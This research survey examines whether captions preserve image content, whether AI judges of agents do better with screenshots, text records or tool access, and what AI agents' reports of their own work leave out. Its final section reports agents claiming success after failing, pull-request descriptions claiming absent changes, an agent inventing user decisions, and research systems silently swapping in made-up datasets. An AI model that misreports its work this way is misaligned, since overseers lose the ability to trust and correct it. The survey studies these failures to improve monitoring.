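| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (open) | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B (open) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 24.9 | 14.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B (open) | 22.4 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 27.5 | 20.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (open) | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

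According to the paper's introduction, open models lose over 40% in robotics scenes, but only LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost that much. That model also sees images much better than it describes them. Its accuracy with the images was within about one point of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but accuracy with its captions was 17 points lower.

A separate model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered the questions from all the captions, so these losses include some of its reading mistakes. The way questions were selected also somewhat inflates GPT-5's accuracy of nearly 98% with the images, because questions went straight into the test when GPT-5 and Gemini both gave the intended answer.

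Most of the time, when the strong models' captions failed, they had left information out. On everyday photos, GPT-5's captions led to a correct answer 86.7% of the time, "cannot answer" 9.7% and a wrong answer 3.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 71.1%, 25.0% and 3.9%.

### Which details go missing

Captions preserve the general situation better than the arrangement and condition of the things in it. Averaged over 24 models, captions scored 86.5% on the setting of a product photo and 82.5% on the activity in a robotics scene. They scored only 62.8% on spatial relations in everyday photos, 64.7% on the layout of documents, and 65.3% on the properties and positions of objects in robotics scenes. The reader found no answer in the caption 36.7% of the time for that last group. One everyday photo showed a scooter with a canopy, and the reader couldn't correctly tell from any model's caption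 whether the canopy was open or closed.

Longer captions help only up to a point. When Yang and colleagues asked for a detailed description instead of a very short caption, the average length rose from about 20 words to more than 300, and accuracy rose by 33.8 percentage points. Asking for a "very long and detailed" caption added about 150 words but raised accuracy by only 0.35 points.

In this test, accuracy fell when the researchers gave the models the list of topics that the questions would cover and asked for a description from each of those perspectives. The resulting captions were the longest of all, yet accuracy was 10.8 points lower on average than with the "very long" prompt, and it fell in 23 of 25 categories. In one example, GPT-5 filled in the list like a form, using brief phrases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score fell by less than a point.

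By contrast, the set questions in Salisbury and colleagues' experiment worked well, perhaps because answering eight concrete questions is easier than covering dozens of abstract headings in one text.

### The same captions under different readers

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, ran a denser test on 13 models, including several from 2026. They wrote 25,650 questions about 346 images and tied each question to one region of the image, which could be part of the background. The reader, Qwen3-32B, could choose "not mentioned", but this earned no credit. Results for five of the models were:

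| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not mentioned | Caption length (tokens, or word fragments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7% | 5.0% | 26.3% | 561 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.1% | 4.6% | 32.4% | 433 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 3.9% | 41.7% | 349 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5% | 3.1% | 49.5% | 222 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 2.0% | 63.6% | 173 |

When the reader did give an answer, it was right 93% to 94% of the time for all 13 models, so the models differed almost entirely in how much their captions left out. As in CaptionQA, the captions did well on scene type and object identity, and poorly on attributes such as colour and material. They also did poorly on counts and camera viewpoint.

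Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may be partly due to how Huang and colleagues built the test. The model wrote the notes on each region and helped write the questions, so the questions may favour details it tends to notice. But GPT-5.5 also helped write the questions, and it finished well down the ranking with much shorter captions.

Huang and colleagues then gave the captions from the three best models to two other reader models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions scored 68.7% with Qwen3-32B, 43.3% with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 78.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. The three captioning models ranked in the same order with all three readers.

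Huang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how readily each reader chooses "not mentioned". Suppose a reader copied Qwen3-32B's answers but guessed among the four options whenever Qwen3-32B chose "not mentioned". It would get about a quarter of those questions right, which would raise the score from 68.7% to about 75.3% with the same captions. An overseer should not want such a reader, because three quarters of its extra answers would be wrong.

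The amount of an image that a caption preserves therefore depends on the questions asked and on the reader, as Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information would predict. No single percentage can measure it, but scores from one reader are still useful for comparing describers.

### Captions in an agent's memory

AI agents that work on long tasks may need to recall a screenshot from many steps earlier. Some memory systems store captions instead of the images. Kim, Min and Jung (2026), in *Read Before You Use*, tested what information this loses. They started with 245 questions. An AI judge, reading the test's own reference captions rather than the images, had found that an agent's memory held all the information needed to answer them. They then had two small models caption the images without seeing the questions. The prompt asked for three to six sentences describing each image in enough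 detail that "someone who cannot see it could answer questions about it".

When GPT-4o-mini's captions replaced the images, 60.8% of the memories still had enough information to answer the question. With Qwen3-VL-4B's captions, 67.3% did. Stronger captioning models would probably lose less.

One image showed a Windows desktop with a small loading spinner beside the mouse pointer. GPT-4o-mini's caption covered the wallpaper, the time, the date and several icons, but left out the spinner. Qwen3-VL-4B described it as a gear icon that probably meant settings. Another showed a whiteboard with crossed-out resignation dates, a sign that someone was still revising their decision to quit. Both models transcribed the main headings, but GPT-4o-mini omitted the dates, and Qwen3-VL-4B mentioned them without noting that they were crossed out. Either caption would have looked thorough to someone who had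 not seen the board.

The drop in accuracy was smaller than the loss of information. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 53.9% of the questions correctly from the original images, 48.6% from its own captions and 46.9% from GPT-4o-mini's. It often missed the relevant detail in the image too, so losing the image reduced its accuracy less than it would reduce a better model's. With the reference captions, its accuracy rose to 75.6%. That comparison favours the reference captions, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that could be answered from them. Even so, a caption that contains the right detail can be easier for a model to use than the image.

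Storing a caption alongside the image did not help, as accuracy was 52.1% with both. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Adding a caption to an image improved four models' answers about the whole scene but worsened their answers about small details. Some answers that were right with the image alone became wrong when the caption was added. Neutral filler of the same length did less damage, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect.

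The value of the original image also depends on what the agent has to remember. *MemEye* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared memories that stored detailed GPT-5.2 captions with memories that stored the images. Captions worked well for questions about whole scenes. On questions that required telling similar objects or people apart, the best caption-based method scored 0.45 and an image-based one 0.66. For fine details such as texture or small print, the best scores were 0.39 with captions and 0.64 with images. These figures are for questions that depend on a single stored fact. The test favours images somewhat, because Guo and colleagues removed or revised questions that a model could answer from a minimal caption.

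The advantage of images shrank when a scene changed over time and the question was about its latest state. The systems often retrieved an outdated image, whereas text made updates easier to track. *OmniMemBench* (2026) found that captions can also leave out needed details in memories that include sound. One stored caption called a piece of music blues-style but omitted the reggae-fusion rhythm and the male singer that the question was about. Yet across four methods, storing the original media scored 0.081 lower on average than storing captions, because a text search often failed to find the right file. An overseer with thousands of screenshots could search the captions to find the relevant screenshot and then open it.

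### Captions written for a known question

The describers in these tests had to choose what to include before anyone asked a question. Someone writing a general caption of the Windows desktop has no particular reason to mention a spinner, and even a caption that lists every icon won't help a reader who needs to know whether the computer was busy. An overseer should probably decide what to check before requesting a description.

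*BLUEX Revisited* (2025) tested whether captions are more useful when the captioner knows the question, and found almost no benefit. It used 610 questions with images from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. GPT-4o captioned each image twice, once without the question and once with the question and its answer options. Eighteen language models then answered from the text. Their average accuracy was 58.3% with the general captions and 58.8% with the question-specific ones. The question-specific captions were about half as long, so knowing the question reduced the amount of text to read without lowering average accuracy. The nine smallest models gained 1.4 points on average from these captions, perhaps because shorter texts are easier for them to use, while the other nine lost 0.3 points.

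This result is a poor guide to what would happen with screenshots or photos. The models answered 54.6% of the questions correctly with no caption, and even the better captions added only about four points, which left little room for a difference. Exam images also exist to support the question, so a general caption of a diagram will probably include the information needed to answer it. A desktop screenshot contains dozens of incidental details, any of which might matter later. Knowing the question should help most when it concerns something a general description would skip.

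The question also has to be specific enough. Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, give the example of a page with car listings in four columns. A model's caption described a two-column grid, but the judge model passed it because the grading criterion required only that the caption mention a grid of cars.

A describer who knows the question can still answer it wrongly, and new questions can come up later. In either case, an overseer can go back to the image only if they have kept the original file.

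## Do AI judges do better with the artifact or with a description?

AI judges do about as well or slightly better when they see screenshots instead of text describing them, and clearly better when they can examine the finished work themselves. Most of the evidence comes from judges of AI agents that operate websites, phones and office software. Judges still miss many errors when they can see the image, so giving them the artifact doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

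### What a judge sees of a web agent's run

Suppose a user asks a web agent to open the product in the second row and second column of a shop's page. At each step, the agent receives the current page, writes some reasoning and takes an action, such as a click. A judge model then gets the user's request and a record of the run, and decides whether the agent succeeded. The record usually includes the agent's actions and reasoning. It may also show some or all of the pages in one of these forms:

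| Form | What it contains | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The visible part of the page, as an image | Anything off screen or hidden in the page's structure |
| Accessibility tree | A text outline of the page's elements, such as buttons, links and their labels | Pictures, colours and much of the visual layout |
| Caption | A model's description of a screenshot | Anything the captioning model didn't mention |
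| Summary of changes | A model's account of what changed from one page to the next | Details that stayed the same, and changes the model missed |

The browser generates the accessibility tree from the page's code, so no one decides what to include. The agent's reasoning is its own description of its work, and most of the judges below read it whatever else they are given.

### Captions, screenshots and summaries

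In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents built on four models, then tested 12 judges on 1,106 of those runs, about 27% of which were successes. Precision and recall in the table are for identifying successes, not defects. AER and NNetNav are earlier judge designs, and the simplified design is Lù and colleagues' own.

| Design and model | Form of the pages | Precision | Recall | Precision on visual tasks |
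|---|---|---|---|---|
| AER, GPT-4o | Caption of the last page | 67.7% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| AER, GPT-4o | Screenshot of the last page | 67.6% | 71.5% | 61.2% |
| Simplified, GPT-4o | Accessibility tree of the last page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 63.0% |
| Simplified, GPT-4o | Screenshot of the last page | 68.1% | 80.3% | 60.7% |
| Simplified, Llama 3.3 | Accessibility tree of the last page | 67.7% | 79.0% | 59.6% |
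| NNetNav, Llama 3.3 | Summary of changes throughout the run | 52.5% | 82.4% | 54.5% |

The two AER judges offer the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in whether they get a caption or a screenshot. Overall, they did equally well. On visual tasks, such as buying the television with the widest bezel, the screenshot judge did better, with 63 of its 103 approvals correct, compared with 56 of 100 for the caption judge, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. On harder tasks in workplace software, the caption judge had the higher precision, 66.7% to 59.3%, but those figures are based on only about 30 approvals per judge. In the simplified design, GPT-4o did slightly better with the accessibility tree than with the screenshot, even on visual tasks.

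The judge that read summaries did much worse. About 220 of the roughly 460 runs it approved had failed. It ran on Llama 3.3 instead of GPT-4o, but the model is probably not the main reason, since Llama 3.3 reached 67.7% precision in the simplified design. The summaries may not fully explain the gap either, because the two Llama judges had different instructions. The summary judge rated each run from 1 to 5, and Lù and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as approval. A stricter cut-off would probably have raised its precision and lowered its recall.

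The form of the last page mattered little partly because the judges took most of their evidence from the agent's actions and reasoning. Lù and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini. Its precision was 60.7% when it saw no page, 61.5% with the accessibility tree, 64.5% with the screenshot and 62.1% with both. Approving runs at random would have given about 27%.

A judge that relies on the agent's reasoning can accept false claims. In the study's shop example, the agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it was the one in the second row and second column. The judge had no screenshot and accepted this. In another run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its explanation.

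The judges were also asked whether the agent had done anything unnecessary that could cause side effects, such as buying extra products. Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree cut GPT-4o mini's recall on this question from 70.8% to 31.9%. Lù and colleagues found a similar pattern for judgments of success, where precision was higher with the screenshot alone than with both, and they suggest that the extra information distracts the judge.

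The figures for side effects support a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-4o mini caught fewer of them with the screenshot because it flagged fewer runs. The experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 runs, or 6.5%, and GPT-4o mini's precision was about 7% with or without the screenshot, so its warnings were hardly better than random. It flagged about 350 runs with the screenshot and about 700 without it. A stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 14% precision on side effects, and its recall was higher with the screenshot (44.4%) than with the tree (34.7%).

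### Seeing the whole run

All the screenshot judges in Lù and colleagues' study saw only the last page. Newer work on phone agents shows what happens when a judge gets images from the whole run. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs across 59 apps, and people labelled 53% of them as successes. One of the judges they tested reads a text record of every action and the elements on each screen, and uses screenshots only where that text is missing. The researchers' own simple judge gets the actions and 48 small screenshots spread over the run, without the agent's reasoning. They also tested a version with only the last screenshot. The accuracy of each judge was:

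| Judge model | Text record of the run | Last screenshot | 48 screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.2% | 83.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.7% | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 83.9% | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.6% | not given | 85.7% |

The judges were 1 to 7 points more accurate with 48 screenshots than with the text record. But for three of the four models with a full set of results, accuracy was higher with the text record than with the last screenshot, so text that covers the whole run can be more useful than an image of how it ended. The text and screenshot judges also had different instructions, so the form of the evidence may not explain the whole gap.

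A second test changed only the inputs. GPT-5-mini was 87.3% accurate with three full-size screenshots. Adding a text outline of the screens made almost no difference (86.9%), adding the agent's reasoning raised accuracy to 88.9%, and adding both raised it to 90.1%, close to the 90.8% it achieved with 48 small screenshots and no outline or reasoning. The agent's reasoning helped on average here, even though it can mislead a judge in individual cases. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained almost nothing from any of the text.

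Showing a judge more images can lower its accuracy if each image has to be smaller. With the same total number of pixels, GPT-5-mini was about as accurate with 12 screenshots (90.3%) as with 48, but only 86.7% accurate with 192 tiny ones.

Wang and colleagues also looked at the runs that at least four of the five existing judge methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini there were 48, and 30 were successes that the judges rejected. In 12 cases, the judges relied too much on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. In another seven, the agent had changed something that the screenshots didn't show. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78 such runs, and in 71 the judges approved a failure. They usually overlooked a condition, such as the word "nearest" in a request for a parking lot, or accepted partly finished work. More screenshots could keep judges from relying too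 much on the last one, but they can't show a change that isn't visible on screen, and they won't help a judge that overlooks part of the request.

### Letting the judge check for itself

Screenshots show only what was on the screen during the run. To find out whether an agent saved a file or changed a database correctly, a judge may need to open the file or query the database. Fixed scripts can do this, but they are rigid. In Lù and colleagues' study, the official scripts had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall. The expected answer for one task was "Acadia National Park", and the script rejected a full sentence that named the park correctly.

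*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could investigate for themselves. The researchers replayed the actions from an agent's run to restore the files, database or office document it left. The judge could then inspect the result with software tools. For web research tasks, it could search the web to check the agent's answers. The test has 516 runs on 155 tasks, and the researchers compared the same models with and without the tools.

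The tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 59.0% to 72.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on slide presentations, 24 on Word documents and 18 on spreadsheets, but only 2 on databases. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 25 points on presentations and 6 on databases. More rounds of investigation also improved the results, and the first few rounds helped most.

Without tools, however, both models had an F1 below 67%, which is what a judge would get by approving everything on a set that is half successes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. Access to the artifact improves a given judge, but a stronger judge working from the record can still do better than a weaker one with access.

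Even the judges with tools sometimes relied on descriptions. Web pages were often too long for them, so they read summaries written by a copy of the same model. Web access still improved GPT-5-mini's results on the research tasks by 5 to 7 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 9 to 19, compared with having no access.

Shi and colleagues also varied how the judge saw the office documents. Screenshots worked best for Word documents, and screenshots combined with accessibility trees worked best for spreadsheets. For presentations, the tree alone worked about as well as the combination. The best form of evidence depends on what the judge has to check, even within office software.

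### When captions were enough

In a large test from Ahmed and colleagues' work on mirages, a judge had to decide whether a model had answered as if a blank or wrong image supported the question. The verdicts hardly changed when the judge saw the images themselves instead of captions.

The judge, GPT-5.5, read the question, the model's answer and a caption of the image the model had actually received. Another model wrote the captions. The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 the images instead of the captions for 12,000 answers to questions with blank or wrong images. It reached the same verdict 97.9% of the time (kappa 0.951), so about 250 verdicts changed.

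Several features of the task made captions safe to use. The judge mostly needed to know what the image showed, and a caption that mentions a black rectangle or a chest X-ray is enough. It didn't need the spatial relations and small details that captions lost on CaptionQA. The researchers also told the judge whether each image was blank, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of a different kind, so a poor caption could do little harm. The main evidence was the model's answer, which the judge could read in full. The captioning model also had nothing to gain from a favourable verdict.

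But this agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were right. The judge used the same model, similar instructions and the same labels in both conditions, so it could have made the same mistakes with captions and with images. Two people labelled a separate set of 420 answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The caption judge found 95.7% of the mirages that people had identified, but people agreed with only 60.4% of its mirage verdicts. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.628. Since the judge's verdicts hardly changed when it got the images, they would probably not have fixed many of these errors.

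Some cases were also hard for people. The first two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 answers about wrong images of the same kind and 13 of 140 answers about blank images.

The captions were probably still useful. A simpler judge that read only the model's answer agreed with people at a kappa of 0.468. It often counted answers as mirages even though they said the image was unrelated to the question. That judge also ran on a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, so the missing captions may explain only part of the difference.

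### Do judges use the image they are given?

When a judge does equally well with a caption and an image, the caption may contain everything the judge needs, or the judge may be making little use of either. High accuracy doesn't show which is true, because Asadi and colleagues found that models can answer many image questions correctly without the image.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice errors when they have the image. They took good answers to questions about images and planted errors in them, such as changing a dalmatian to a labrador. They also edited AI-generated images so that they broke the laws of physics, for instance by making shadows point toward the light, or no longer matched the request. The final set has more than 4,000 changes, all checked by people.

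The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each range in the table runs from the best judge to the worst:

| Method | Missed errors in text about an image | Missed errors in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Score one output | 32.3–44.1% | 46.2–54.8% |
| Score one output on several named criteria | 24.6–33.3% | 33.0–46.5% |
| Compare the flawed output with the good one | 13.1–22.8% | 31.5–36.1% |
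| Compare them on several named criteria | 11.6–15.7% | 17.7–25.9% |
| Score the flawed output with the good one as a reference | 15.1–21.8% | 21.7–30.0% |

What counted as a miss depended on the method. When the judge scored one output at a time, a miss meant the planted error didn't change the score. In a comparison, it meant the judge didn't choose the good output. When the judge had a reference, it meant the flawed output got a perfect score.

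Comparison also made judges react to harmless changes, such as a paraphrase, although it looks like the best method. When they compared texts on named criteria, the judges preferred one version in 78% to 88% of the harmless cases, about as often as they chose the correct version when there was a real error (84% to 88%). When they scored one output at a time with the plain prompt, 56% to 68% of real errors in text changed the score, but so did 50% to 57% of harmless changes. A judge can therefore appear to detect errors when it is partly reacting to any difference. Some of the harmless changes began as attempted errors that the human reviewers decided didn't deserve a lower score, so they may have been harder to ignore than ordinary rewording.

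The judges sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score. Giving them more time to reason didn't consistently help. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in most of the comparisons, but it may have had an advantage because it had also written the good answers and planted the errors in them. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found that multimodal judges tend to favour their own captions even when they can see the image.

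When a judge misses an error, we can't tell from that alone whether it ignored the image, looked but failed to see the problem, or could see the problem but gave it too little weight. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the last in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. Judges often preferred the more informative of two answers even when they could recognize that it conflicted with the image.

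Zou and colleagues address this bias by having the judge first correct the answers against the image, then compare the original answers with the corrected version. This reduced the bias by up to 17% and improved performance by up to 9.8%. The corrected version is itself a description, but the judge writes it for one decision with the image in view.

### Testing whether the verdict follows the image

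A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a chart has a bar at 40, and a text about the chart wrongly puts it at 60. If the tester moves the bar to 60, a judge that uses the chart should now approve the text.

If the verdict stays the same, it is tempting to conclude that the judge ignores images. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, show why this can be a mistake. The judge may have read the original chart correctly but failed to register the edit. They call this the *perceptibility confound*, and they use a second test to detect it. The two tests work as follows:

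- In the *edit test*, the text stays the same and the image changes so that the false text becomes true. The score is the share of verdicts that change, minus the share that change when the tester merely re-encodes the image without altering its content.
- In the *detection test*, the image stays the same. The score is how often the judge rates a correct text above one with a planted visual error. A judge that ignores the image would score at most 50% on average, and less if it often gave both texts the same rating.

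Let p₁ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, p₂ the share of edited images in which it does so, and n the share of verdicts that change after re-encoding. Suppose the verdict depends only on whether the judge's reading matches the text, and the judge never misreads the original as the planted false value. Then the judge passes the detection test exactly when it reads the original correctly, and its verdict follows the edit exactly when it reads the edited image correctly:

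detection score = p₁

edit score = p₂ − n

Subtracting one from the other gives the share of edits that the judge missed although it could read the original:

p₁ − p₂ = detection score − edit score − n

Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.50 on detection and 0.20 on edits. Missed edits account for 0.26 of the 0.30 gap, and unstable verdicts account for the other 0.04.

Khanbayov and Kurban ran both tests on nine judges with four sets of questions. On the two larger sets, of about 100 questions each, every judge scored higher on the detection test than on the edit test. The typical judge changed its verdict to match only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read. In 6 of the 36 combinations of judge and question set, the edit score was below 0.20 but the detection score was above 0.50. Someone who relied on the edit test alone would have wrongly concluded that the judge ignored the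 image in those cases.

The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-Vision, which detected every planted error on a set of 22 science questions but had an edit score of zero. Part of the problem was the scoring, because the judge's rating moved after the edit but not far enough to cross the line between rejection and approval.

Another common test is to replace the image with a blank one, but this mainly shows whether the judge reacts to having an image at all. The four commercial judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when given a blank image, but in only 57% when given an unrelated one. A judge that used the image's content should have reacted to both.

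A judge that uses the image may still use it badly. Seven of the nine judges averaged between 0.48 and 0.65 on the detection test, so they failed to favour the correct text in at least a third of cases. Most of these models are at least a generation old. The newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the best average on both tests, 0.87 on detection and 0.70 on edits.

Neither score predicted how well a judge would choose among candidate answers. On chart questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose an answer with a visual error 11% of the time, the lowest rate of the judges compared, despite its poor averages on both tests. VisualPRM-8B, a model trained to check reasoning about images, had much better averages but chose such an answer 42% of the time. To find out whether a judge will choose well, an overseer should therefore test it on choices like the ones it will face, including answers with planted errors and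 answers with harmless changes.

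## What do AI agents' reports of their own work leave out?

AI agents' reports leave out errors, shortcuts and missing changes, and agents often present unfinished work as complete. The agent that writes the report also did the work, and it may benefit if the overseer approves it.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a login bug and publish the new version of a website. The agent replies, "Fixed. All tests pass, and the new version is live." The developer has to check each of these claims in a different place. The code change shows whether the agent edited the login code, the log shows whether it ran the tests, and the website shows whether the new version is live.

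### Pull requests that claim missing changes

Coding agents often deliver their work as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a code change into a project, with a written description for the reviewer. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Their detector gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

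score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

*Scope* reflects whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. *File types* reflects whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. *Task type* reflects whether the wording suits the request's label, such as "bug fix". The 406 descriptions (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 counted as badly mismatched.

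| Agent | Pull requests | Badly mismatched | Accepted if mismatched | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Copilot's rate is about 20 times Devin's, though the figures for Claude Code and Devin depend on only 2 and 11 cases.

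Two annotators then sorted 432 pull requests whose descriptions partly or badly mismatched the code. In 45.4% of these mismatched pull requests, the description claimed changes that weren't in the code. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or generic text. The detector picked many of the requests that the annotators read, so they may have seen too few of the kinds of mismatch it overlooks.

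The detection method had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of only 54.8% on 600 requests that the researchers labelled by hand. Those figures are consistent with it catching 23 of 42 badly mismatched descriptions. If it did equally well on the full dataset, the true number of mismatches would be about 550 (2.4%). If mismatches were as common among all unflagged requests as among the unflagged ones in the sample, the number would be more than 1,000 (4.6%). Neither estimate is reliable, because the researchers chose the sample to cover a range of agents, tasks and scores, but the true rate is probably higher than the 1.7% the method flagged.

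The detector also can't verify that a description is true. If an agent says it fixed a crash and makes edits of a plausible size to the right kind of file, the description passes even if the program still crashes.

Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions badly mismatched their code changes, and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in the agents, but the data are observational, and Copilot accounts for much of the gap. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched requests, and maintainers accepted 8 of those. Some may have contained no code to accept, since the researchers advise reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 83%. Mismatched requests were still less likely to be accepted after the researchers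 controlled for the agent, the task and the size of the change, but they did not measure the code's quality.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reach a more favourable conclusion from the same collection of pull requests. They used CodeBERT, a model that represents text and code as lists of numbers, to measure how similar each description was to its code. The average similarity, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.94 for 24,014 requests by agents and 0.93 for 5,081 by people.

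The two studies are compatible, because Ogenrwot and Businge included only requests that maintainers had merged. In Gong and colleagues' data, about 0.6% of merged requests were badly mismatched, compared with 6% of the rest. High similarity also shows only that a description and the code are about the same thing. A description that says "adds a login test" could score well against a change that deletes the test. Gong and colleagues tried a detector based on this kind of similarity, using a different model. Of the descriptions it flagged, 8.3% were badly mismatched, barely more than the roughly 7% expected from flagging descriptions in that sample at random.

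### What only the log shows

The code change can't show whether the agent ran the tests or what happened when it did. For that the overseer needs the log, and where to look depends on how the report misleads:

- **The log contradicts a claim.** In one real session, an agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up a specific choice for each question and saved them all in a file as the user's decisions. The log entry for any one of the questions is enough to expose this.
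- **The report doesn't mention an error.** An agent may see a request to a server time out and then describe only the parts that worked. The overseer has to go through the log for failures and check whether the report mentions each one.
- **The agent never ran a check.** If an agent writes "all tests pass" without having run any, the log contains no test command. The overseer has to search the whole log to be sure, and the log has to be complete. Even then, the search shows only that the agent had no basis for the claim. The tests might still pass, and the way to find out is to run them.

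Developers often encounter inaccurate reports from coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had reported its work inaccurately in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they found. Typically, it said that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was wrong. In over a quarter of these cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction and reported that it had followed it.

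The count includes only misreports that a developer noticed and complained about. It omits misreports that the developer believed and errors that the developer fixed without comment.

Researchers have also had an AI judge read whole transcripts of 8,600 sessions, whether or not anyone complained. Some sessions came from their own coding work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset that also supplied over a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions. They found severe overstatement, meaning that the agent's conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, in about 2% of sessions. Omissions were harder to detect than false claims, because finding an omission meant checking the entire transcript. Yang, He and colleagues' figure of 37% for work reports is much higher, but it also covers less serious cases.

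It isn't clear whether agents are getting more honest. Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections became rarer per message between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share involving inaccurate reports grew. Because there were fewer objections per message, the larger share doesn't necessarily mean that misreports became more frequent. The share may also have grown because command-line sessions became more common. Developers delegate larger tasks in command-line tools, and inaccurate reports feature in 26.7% of objections there, compared with 20.4% in code editors. Within each type of tool, the growth was not statistically significant.

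### Agents that report success after failing

A log can look normal when the work has failed. In one test, a browser agent running on Llama 3.3 logged in to a website correctly. It saw the "Logout" link, which proved it was logged in, and clicked it. It then cited the "Login" link that reappeared as proof of success. Every step ran without an error message, but a glance at the final page would have shown that the agent was logged out.

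The developer who ran this test then ran two other models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times each on four small web tasks. After each of the 160 runs, a script checked the final page against a condition the agent had never seen. In 91 runs, the agent reported success although the page was in the wrong state. Five runs hit the step limit before the agent reached a conclusion, and no agent ever reported that it had failed.

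Both models logged in successfully every time, but on a counting task they falsely reported success in 38 of 40 runs. Every agent that finished reported success, so the reports were as uninformative as the constant "task complete" message in the cheap-talk models, though here the agents may have failed to detect their errors. When the developer ended the session during the login task, Mistral Small detected that the login page had returned and reported this in 18 of 20 runs.

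The test was one person's work and used models well behind the best available, so the rates may not apply to stronger agents. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that stronger agents also overstated their results in a test by the research group Epoch AI. The agents tried to invent a training method for AI models, and their results were compared with those of a recent method by human researchers that the models had never seen. They ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best result achieved 15% of the human method's gain. This early version of the test used a single research problem, but it had a measured result to check the write-ups against, which a reader of an AI-written paper usually lacks.

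### Research papers without the logs and code

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a machine-learning project and write a paper about it. They invented a classification task for both systems, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data. They deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that a sound method should score no more than about 80% or 70%.

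The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. In these and two others, it had tested its method on a reduced or made-up dataset instead of the one provided, and it sometimes left this out of the paper. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and didn't disclose this in either paper. The reason recorded in its logs was to speed up training or prototyping.

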